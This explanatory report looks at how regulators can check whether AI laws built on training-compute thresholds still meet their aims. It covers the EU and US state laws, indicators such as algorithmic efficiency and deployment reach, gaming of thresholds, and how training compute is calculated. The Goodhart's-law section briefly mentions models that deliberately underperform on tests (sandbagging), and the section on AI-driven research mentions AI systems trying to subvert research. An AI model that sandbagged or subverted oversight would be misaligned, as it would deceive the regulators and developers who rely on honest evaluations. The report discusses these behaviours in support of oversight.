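# Monitoring whether AI regulation meets its aims using compute and deployment indicators

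## What regulators measure and which laws use it

Several governments now regulate advanced AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. A company that trains a model with more than a set amount, called a compute threshold, takes on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting dangerous failures to the government. The threshold is 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in California, New York and Illinois, and a tenth of that, 10^25, in the European Union.

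A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as engineers find ways to get the same ability out of less computation. Suppose that a company trains a model in 2026 with slightly more than 10^26 operations, so that California's law covers it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, cites research that estimated these improvements to be equivalent to doubling the available computation every nine months. At that rate, a company could match the 2026 model two years later with about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth of the threshold. Legislators would have as much reason to worry about the later model as about the original, but its developer would owe no duties for it. The nine-month figure is an old estimate, and a slower rate would delay this outcome but not prevent it.

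Choosing a better number at the outset only buys time. A regulator has to go on measuring after the legislature has finished.

### Training, FLOP and capability

These models are very long lists of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input becomes an output. Training finds good values for the weights. In the main phase, pre-training, the developer's computers run a very large amount of text or other data through the model, repeatedly comparing its predictions with the data and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Shorter phases usually follow, in which developers fine-tune the model on material for particular tasks or apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. Once the model is in use, a stage called inference, every answer also requires computation.

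A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second without pause would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

Legislators took an interest in this total because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Researchers found regular mathematical relationships, now called scaling laws, in which a model's error on data it was not trained on falls as compute, data and the number of weights increase. The model's usefulness also increases, though less evenly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers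 attribute such jumps to the scoring method, since all-or-nothing scores hide gradual improvement. They may be right, but the jumps still matter to regulators because many harms are also all-or-nothing. For example, attack software either gets into a network or fails.

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that many techniques applied after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase, at a small fraction of the cost. A developer can also get better answers from the same weights by using more compute on each one. Specialised models for biology and chemistry can also be dangerous, and they may need very little compute by the standards of a large language model. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool,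 to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

The reasons to use compute anyway are mostly practical. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and an outsider can in principle check it afterwards. Because it is a count, it leaves less room for argument than a judgement about risk would. The largest training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms. The article concludes that a legislature should use compute as a filter to pick out models for closer examination, and should provide a way to update the threshold.

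### Three indicators, and drift in two directions

An indicator is a measurable quantity that regulators track in place of something legislators care about but cannot measure directly. Training compute is the indicator that laws already use. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, so it determines how capable a model at a compute threshold is in any particular year. Deployment reach is how widely people use a model, which a regulator can gauge by users, business customers, revenue or volume of use. Two models with identical training compute may differ greatly in how much harm they can do if ten researchers use one and a hundred million people use the other.

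None of the four compute-based laws sets a threshold based on algorithmic efficiency. Reach enters the laws indirectly. The American states use a company's annual revenue to decide which developers owe the heavier duties, but revenue is a rough guide to the size of the business and a rougher one to the use of any single model. The EU's definition of "systemic risk", as given in the annotated text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, includes risk that has a significant impact on the European market because of a model's reach.

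Drift is a growing gap between what a rule was meant to cover or achieve and what it covers or achieves now. A rule with a fixed compute threshold can come to cover both too little and too much, because better algorithms let capable models stay below the threshold while rising budgets push more models above it. The compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. In 2017 only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP; within several years more than 200 had. A July 2026 comparison on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP so far, and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If they are right, a law written for a few leading developers could end up applying to scores of unremarkable models and still miss one that has dangerous abilities but was cheap to train. Adding a revenue threshold reduces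 the overreach by sparing smaller companies the heavier duties, but it doesn't bring in capable models that fall below the compute threshold.

### Compliance, coverage and harm

People who ask whether an AI law is working may want to know whether companies comply with it, whether it covers the right models, or whether harm falls. Compliance includes, for example, whether a large developer in California has published its safety framework and reports incidents on time. Coverage is the share of the models or developers the legislature meant to regulate that fall under the law's definitions. A regulator can measure it only by looking beyond the companies that already report.

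The law exists to prevent harm, but harm is the hardest of the three to observe. California's statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of property damage. Several years without such an incident would be very weak evidence that the law works, as would perfect compliance if the law's definition of covered models left out the dangerous ones.

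Legal duties can only reduce harm from the models they cover. Coverage also affects what the state can learn. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but only encourages reports about models below that threshold. Members of the public may also report incidents, but they seldom know what happens inside a developer. So if risky models fell below the threshold, the official count of incidents could fall while the real number rose, and a regulator who looked only at the count would mistake this for success.

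Measuring coverage requires deciding whom the legislature meant to reach, and SB 53 supports two answers. Its findings describe a need to track "the very most advanced artificial intelligence systems" without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. On that reading, the cheaper model of 2028 is rightly no longer covered, because by then it is two years behind the best. But the law defines catastrophic risk by abilities, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and these remain just as dangerous after someone else builds a better model. The legislators evidently saw this problem, because they acknowledged in another finding that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

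### The laws that use a compute line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A provider may contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and, under *Article 55*, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

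The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 but did not change the threshold. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes no changes to the articles between 50 and 56, so the articles that define systemic-risk models and set their providers' duties stand as before. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's presentation of the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. The same article empowers the Commission to amend the figure and lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for doing so.

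In the American states, the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, which is a foundation model (one with broad training data and a wide range of possible tasks) whose developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total. Under both California's text and the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer cannot exempt a model by arguing that it is harmless, and an official cannot include a smaller model because it is dangerous. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

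New York's RAISE Act at first used compute to identify large developers as well, until an amendment substituted California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the main duty as establishing and publishing safety protocols. Among the remaining differences from California's law, it highlights the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Illinois went further than either state by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, but certain duties, including the audit, do not begin until 1 January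 2028. Under the bill text, the duty to publish a safety framework also begins on that later date.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line for heavier duties | Start | Main duties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | 2 August 2025 | Evaluate models, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | AI Act Service Desk; Future of Life Institute; *Article 55* |
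| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers: transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: published safety framework; regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: published safety protocols | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; Pozza and colleagues |
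| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | All frontier developers: transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers: disclosure statement; published safety framework; yearly independent audit | Illinois General Assembly; Latham & Watkins |

The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which in practice includes every major developer in the world.

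### Two federal orders

The 10^26 figure predates all of these statutes. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that it matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. That was the first compute threshold any government put into effect. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A rule the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have required developers to tell the government about their current and planned training, the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and their safety measures. The order also directed American cloud providers to check and report on their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order on taking office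 in January 2025.

The 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended, but the circumstances in which officials chose it had changed. In 2023 the threshold was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and above that of every model known at the time. The EU's lower threshold, 10^25, already covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The states put a figure that had been just above the largest known models into laws that start to apply in 2026 and 2027, after several developers have crossed it.

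President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies, and can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

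Under a test of ability, a model that can break into networks qualifies however little compute its developer used to train it, whereas better algorithms can bring an equally capable model below a compute threshold. But a developer cannot be sure whether a model qualifies until there is something to test, and outsiders cannot check a classified threshold or notice when it changes. SB 53 directs California's officials to favour definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that other parties can verify, and a compute threshold meets both criteria better than a test of ability does. The federal test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

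## Choosing a few indicators that match the law's aims

A regulator could collect hundreds of figures about AI, but few would show whether a particular law still works. To find those few, the regulator first states the law's aim in a sentence, then writes down what must be true for each of the law's definitions to serve that aim. Any of these assumptions may be wrong, or may become wrong as the technology changes, so for each one the regulator picks a quantity that would move if the assumption failed.

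Legislators make the same connections when they draft a law. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) breaks the work into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric corresponds to features of those models, at what value of that metric the risk begins, and what to require of models above it. The answers depend on each other, so a mistake about the metric carries over to the threshold and the duties based on it.

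Take a law that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable models and uses the definitions common to California, New York and Illinois. The chain might look like this:

| What the law does | What has to be true | What would move if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | A model needs at least that much training compute to be dangerous enough to matter | The least training compute with which any developer has reached a fixed level of dangerous ability |
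| Leaves everyone else alone | Only a few leading developers train above the line | The number of models and developers above 10^26 FLOP |
| Puts heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue | The most widely used models come from companies of that size | The number of people using smaller developers' models |
| Relies on developers to assess their own models | People at the company do or check most of the work of building them | The share of AI research that AI systems complete without human review |

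The first row measures algorithmic efficiency, the second comes from training compute figures, and the third is part of deployment reach. The last row needs its own indicator.

The assumption about training compute matters most. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major law on advanced AI, in force or in draft, relied on the belief that developers improve models mainly by pre-training them with more compute and data. By then, leading companies had reportedly been disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs, while "reasoning" models, which use more compute on each answer, were still improving. Other researchers disputed that pre-training had stalled, but if even part of the improvement comes from elsewhere, capability can rise while pre-training compute stays the same. More companies might then reach the frontier, and officials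 who had relied on knowing the few leading developers would lose track of which companies were at the frontier.

### Why a few, and why more than one

Every indicator takes money to collect and time to interpret. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that receiving and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. It also warns that reporting systems in other fields have sometimes asked for so much information that the useful parts were lost among the rest.

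Adding indicators also adds false alarms. Suppose that each indicator has a one-in-twenty chance of crossing its alarm level by accident in any year. With three independent indicators, the regulator would face at least one false alarm in about 14% of years. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics for that subject alone, and fourteen independent indicators would raise the figure to about 51%. Indicators that move together would produce fewer separate alarms but also add less information. An office that investigates a false alarm every other year will probably start to ignore alarms.

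A single indicator is not enough. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP could grow exactly as forecast while a developer below that threshold reached the same abilities with a tenth of the compute. Some figures also mean little on their own. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company using AI in more of its high-stakes research decisions, which is much more worrying if the defect rate in AI-produced work is also rising.

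### Selection criteria, and the case for training compute

A good indicator is relevant to the law's aim, available early, inexpensive to collect, hard to manipulate and open to outside checks. Outside checks are easy to neglect. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may have little effect if companies alone decide whether it applies to them.

Heim and Koessler recommend training compute as a first filter because it does well on most of these criteria. A developer knows it before training, and a cloud provider can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. With its methods unchanged, a developer can't use less compute without getting a less capable model. Compute also tracks cost: at 2024 prices, by their optimistic estimate, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about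 $7 million. They rated eleven possible metrics in what they call a first-pass ranking, which includes these five:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evading | Known in advance? | Outsiders can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Tests of capability | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Before release, but not before development | Medium |
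| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | Sometimes before release, but not before development | Medium |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |
| Harm | High | Low | Medium | No | Medium |

Training compute has a weaker link to risk than any other metric here, except the number of users for some risks. Heim and Koessler accept this. Compute correlates imperfectly with a model's error, as does error with capability and capability with risk. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least until developers scaled them up further. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack. They would therefore use a compute threshold to trigger notification and testing, plus a few precautions that a company could drop if tests showed they were unnecessary.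 Test results would determine which lasting safety measures to require.

Heim and Koessler's argument also affects how a regulator should interpret gains in algorithmic efficiency. If developers need half as much compute for the same capability, they say, a regulator might need to lower the threshold by up to half. If defences improve in the meantime, a model of the same ability poses less risk, and the right threshold may fall more slowly or even rise.

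These ratings are for thresholds, which determine what a company must do and so have to be measurable before training or release. An indicator for judging the law can be measured later, as long as that is before the harm occurs. For example, the number of users is a poor basis for duties that begin before training, because nobody knows it yet, but it can show a year later that a hundred million people use a model the law doesn't cover.

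### Measuring context or harm instead

Critics of compute thresholds object that risk comes from how people use a system. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, describes the Dutch tax agency's use of a simple risk-profiling algorithm to look for benefits fraud. The algorithm used attributes such as dual nationality and income, and needed so little computing power that no compute threshold would have covered it. The agency wrongly pursued minorities and low-income families for debts, and the consequences included family separations and suicides.

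This is a strong argument against using compute to decide the scope of AI law in general, which Heim and Koessler also oppose. They would leave discrimination in welfare or hiring to rules about those uses, whatever the size of the model. The argument is weaker against a compute threshold in a law about mass-casualty attacks and loss of control, because such a law was never meant to cover a benefits algorithm. But context also matters for catastrophic risk, for example when companies let a model operate important systems, which is a reason to measure deployment reach alongside compute.

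Van der Geest also suggests comparing each model with the best performers of the day, so that the threshold adjusts automatically. That would suit a law meant to cover the most advanced models, but not one aimed at fixed abilities, because a dangerous model would no longer be covered once better models appeared.

AI catastrophes are likely to be too rare for a regulator to judge a law by counting them. Cary Coglianese, a legal scholar who studies how to evaluate regulation, argues that the best indicators are almost always those that measure the problem a rule was meant to solve. This is clearly right for road deaths or air pollution, which are common enough to measure. But suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year without a law, and the law halves it. The probability of a decade with no catastrophe would then be about 60% without the law and 78% with it. Such a decade would be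 likely either way, and if a catastrophe did happen, the regulator would learn of the problem too late to prevent it.

Smaller incidents are more common, but changes in their number are hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that documented reports of AI incidents are increasing. The increase could mean that AI is doing more damage, that more people are using it, or that more people are reporting what goes wrong. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Bommasani and colleagues note that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They advise requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, starting with a narrow definition of a reportable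 incident and widening it later.

Incident reports are still worth having because they can reveal kinds of harm nobody thought to look for. But a raw count of incidents is close to useless as a measure of whether the law is working. The number of incidents per million users would be better, but calculating it would require figures on deployment reach. The earlier indicators are less direct, but a regulator can act on them in time.

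### Thresholds based on the developer, cost, model or impact

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at the request of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and published it three months before the legislature passed SB 53. They compare four types of threshold, based on the developer's properties, such as headcount or revenue; the resources used to build a model, including training compute; the model's performance in tests, for example at finding software vulnerabilities; and the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. By default, they advise choosing the type that matches the law's purpose, then asking when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it.

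They advise against generic thresholds based on the developer, such as headcount. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential model, and even OpenAI and Anthropic had few employees by the standards of big business. A headcount threshold could miss such companies yet cover a large, established firm that was only experimenting with AI. They don't rule out training compute, but say it should never be used alone. Besides the familiar problem of efficiency, they note that models for text, images and other media need very different amounts of compute. Developers also increasingly train models on the output of other models, which they say makes compute difficult to account for.

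Tests and measures of impact are the indicators closest to a safety law's aims, and the report calls them promising. But officials would have to agree on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model, which anyone can download and run, may not know how many people use it. The report therefore suggests that governments develop ways to test models and measure their impact. It also asks legislatures to let officials replace a metric as well as change its value.

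SB 53 combined compute with a threshold for the developer's revenue. The revenue threshold fits the legislature's wish to spare smaller companies, and the report considers revenue appropriate for that aim. It is less suited to preventing catastrophe, since a small company can build a dangerous model. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act gives the regulator further criteria for designating a model, including its size, training data, test results and number of registered end users, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria don't identify.

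Test results become less useful as an indicator over several years, because a test can no longer show further progress once the best models score close to full marks. Chan and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached that point on all of the company's cyber evaluations. Test questions can also leak into training data, and results vary with the tools and instructions a tester gives the model. A regulator can avoid the ceiling on scores by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed score, which is a measure of algorithmic efficiency, instead of tracking the highest score.

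### How much AI research AI does

Developers now use AI to write code, run experiments and analyse results for the next generation of models. If this speeds up research, every regulatory threshold will go out of date sooner. It may also leave fewer people who understand how a model was built, and the companies' own assessments depend on those people.

Companies' published figures suggest rapid change. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level human direction, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 70% of its researchers use four or more AI agents. Anthropic's figure is a share of work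 and OpenAI's is a share of staff, so they don't show which company has automated more.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, and they name four promising metrics: how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert the research, how a company divides its compute between activities, and what share of its research spending goes on compute. That share would rise if a company replaced researchers with AI agents, because the company would spend more on compute and less on salaries. The share would also rise if the company bought more chips for a larger training run, which is one reason to collect more than one metric.

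*When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), classes information from inside companies as a trailing indicator, because AI systems acquire an ability before companies put it to use. Tests of research skill would show changes earlier but reflect real work less well. Even the company information could give early warning to a regulator concerned with thresholds, since automation should come before any efficiency gain it causes. The experts disagreed about whether automation would make progress accelerate or level off, and CSET warns that new data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain away the other's evidence.

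In January 2026 CSET found that existing laws did little to make such indicators public. Several proposals followed that year:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give developers seven days to report evidence that a model can autonomously speed up the development of more powerful AI, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.
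- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, as Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, explain. A revised version was one of three major federal AI bills under discussion on 4 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
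- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, announced in August, would let federal evaluators ask for estimates of the work that AI completes without human review, and for the methods behind them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* reports that taking part in the evaluations would remain voluntary.
- In September Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, writing in a personal capacity, called for mandatory reporting of four indicators: the share of research that is automated, the rate of progress, the division of research spending and the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also want auditors inside the companies.
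- In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports.

Only some of these acts would produce a number that a regulator could track from year to year. The reports under the FRONTIER Act would describe risks, and those under the AI Incident Reporting Act would arrive only after an incident. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would produce numbers, but companies could decline to take part.

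Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want companies to publish their progress towards automation but oppose requiring it by law. They would limit mandates to matters such as risk management, incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Some participants in CSET's workshop feared that strict rules would make companies more guarded than they are in informal talks with officials, and would write into law a list of questions that soon went out of date. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, a February 2026 essay, concedes that the public mostly relies on faith in the companies, but opposes safety standards for now because policymakers might design them badly. That is a better argument against standards than against asking for figures. The case for a mandate is that voluntary figures can't be compared, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's show, and that a company can stop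 publishing them when they become embarrassing. A short list of common definitions, which officials could revise without new legislation, would address much of the workshop participants' concern.

### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. The general form, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes worse when people use it as a target. An indicator is useful only because it usually moves together with the outcome it is meant to track. Once a company gains by moving the indicator, it will look for the easiest way to do so, which may leave that outcome unchanged.

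Capability tests are especially vulnerable to gaming. Heim and Koessler describe how a developer could build a model that does badly on a particular benchmark but keeps the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, or could choose which tests to run. A developer could also make a model underperform on purpose, or a deceptive model could do so itself, which researchers call sandbagging. These tactics become more attractive if a low score means fewer legal duties.

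Training compute is harder to game, but only while methods stay the same. Van der Geest warns that developers may deliberately optimise models to stay below a threshold. Heim and Koessler regard efficiency gains as natural progress rather than evasion. They are probably right about most of them, since more efficient training saves developers money with or without a threshold. But a developer near the threshold has an extra reason to use less compute in training and more in producing each answer. The motive matters little to the regulator, because either way the law doesn't cover a capable model.

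Officials can reduce the incentive to distort the indicators they use to check the law by keeping them separate from the quantity that decides a company's duties. A developer just under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP gains directly by staying there, but gains much less from distorting an industry-wide estimate of algorithmic efficiency, because that estimate doesn't decide its duties for a particular model. Some incentive remains because a high estimate could lead officials to lower the threshold for everyone, so companies that supply their own data may still skew it. Officials can also check the compute figures for signs of gaming. If many models were at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and hardly any were just above 10^26, developers would probably be designing around the threshold.

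## Measuring training compute

Developers and outside researchers calculate training compute rather than measure it directly, using either the size of the model and its training data or the number of chips and how long they ran. A rough figure is enough for a model far above or below a compute threshold. Near the threshold, whether the model exceeds it can depend on one uncertain input or on which parts of the work the law counts.

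### Calculating from the model

For most language models, training compute in FLOP is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, which are mostly the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens, the words and fragments of words that make up the training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for a single token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working back from the error to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the developer runs the same data through the model several times, D includes every repetition.

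Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold in the American states. Another two trillion tokens would raise it to about 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a model with 3.8 billion parameters that was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another model in the guidelines has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

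Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters to process each token. For these models, P should include only the active parameters, as explained in *Estimation* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of models. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and 200 billion of them are active, using the total would overstate its compute tenfold.

### Calculating from the hardware

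The other method needs no information about the model:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reach on average. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large training runs at about 30 to 50%.

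At full speed, 30,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second would perform about 2.33 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. California's law would cover a model trained in such a run at 45% utilisation (about 1.05 × 10^26 operations) but not at 40% (about 9.3 × 10^25). The cutoff is just under 43% utilisation, well inside the typical range.

Before training, a developer can only forecast utilisation. Afterwards, it can measure utilisation from its own logs, which an auditor could also examine. Outsiders usually have to guess. One of the European Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates about 10^23 FLOP, which is also the threshold above which it normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The unrounded estimate is 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation,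 it would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

Peak speed can also be misleading because it depends on the number format, and chips generally work faster with less precise numbers. The developers of one medical model didn't report its format, and Epoch AI judged that this alone could change its estimate of training compute by a factor of four. Epoch AI and the European Commission both count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Epoch AI also counts a combined multiply-and-add instruction as two operations. A developer who counted it as one would report half the total, and the definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) don't rule this out.

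The two methods can disagree even when every input is correct. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. A run that repeated every prediction step would perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. The Commission excludes this repeated work from the total, while SB 53 has no rule on whether to count it. If the chips in the example reached 45% utilisation but repeated all those steps, the count under the Commission's rule would be about 7.9 × 10^25 instead of 1.05 × 10^26.

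### What the laws count

Modern training involves much more than one long run. Developers often use synthetic data, which another model generates. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward model may score the model's answers. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". A law has to specify which of these activities count toward a model's total training compute.

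The European Commission defines training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, it generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with a list of exceptions. SB 53 has a shorter rule, which counts the original training run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but it does not define a material modification.

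The last column of this table gives made-up figures for one model.

| Use of compute | EU rule for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 | Example (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | 7 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including samples the developer throws away | No mention | 1 × 10^25 |
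| Generating synthetic data that is public | Does not count | No mention | None |
| Training reward models | Does not count | No mention | 5 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | Does not count | No mention | 2 × 10^26 |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Does not count | No mention | 3 × 10^26 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Does not count | No mention | 1 × 10^24 |

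The activities that SB 53 names add up to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, so the model falls just below the law's threshold. Counting the compute used to generate the private synthetic data, as the EU rule does, raises the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. SB 53's wording is open to dispute because a list of what the total "shall include" need not be complete. An official could argue that producing training data is part of training, but a developer near the threshold would have a strong incentive to disagree.

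Reinforcement learning raises a similar question. The model first generates answers, using about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer may then train on only some of them. A developer who applied the formula with the factor of 6 only to the answers it kept would leave out the compute used to generate the rest. The EU's general rule seems to count that compute. California's statute names reinforcement learning, but it is unclear whether the compute counts there.

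Research and discarded runs are the largest omission by volume. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at all three. Leaving the rest out is defensible because a failed experiment contributes to a model only through what the researchers learn from it. If they learn how to train with less compute, the effect will appear in measures of algorithmic efficiency. Counting the experiment would also require a rule for dividing its compute among the later models that benefited. But a regulator shouldn't treat training compute as a measure of a developer's total effort.

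### Distillation, synthetic data and reward models

The omissions matter more when they hide capability. Epoch AI, in an analysis written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, argues that training compute was a reasonable proxy when the EU drafted its Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of the total. Since then, developers have come to rely on techniques that improve models without adding much to the official count. Google DeepMind has an interest in how governments regulate its models, but the analysis's examples don't rely on the company's claims.

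Distillation is the clearest case. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta later distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. The table includes a potential 2 × 10^26 FLOP from distillation that neither law counts toward the student's total. If one company makes both models, California's law may still cover the company because the teacher is above the threshold, but the company would owe no transparency report for the student. If the student was trained on another company's model, its developer may not qualify as a frontier developer.

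If the teacher's training compute were counted in full, every student's total would include it, so a model small enough to run on a phone could count as a frontier model. A teacher with ten students would also have its compute counted ten times. The European Commission's exclusion avoids these problems, but it treats a distilled model as if its developer had trained it from scratch. Unlike California's officials, the Commission can still designate an especially capable student.

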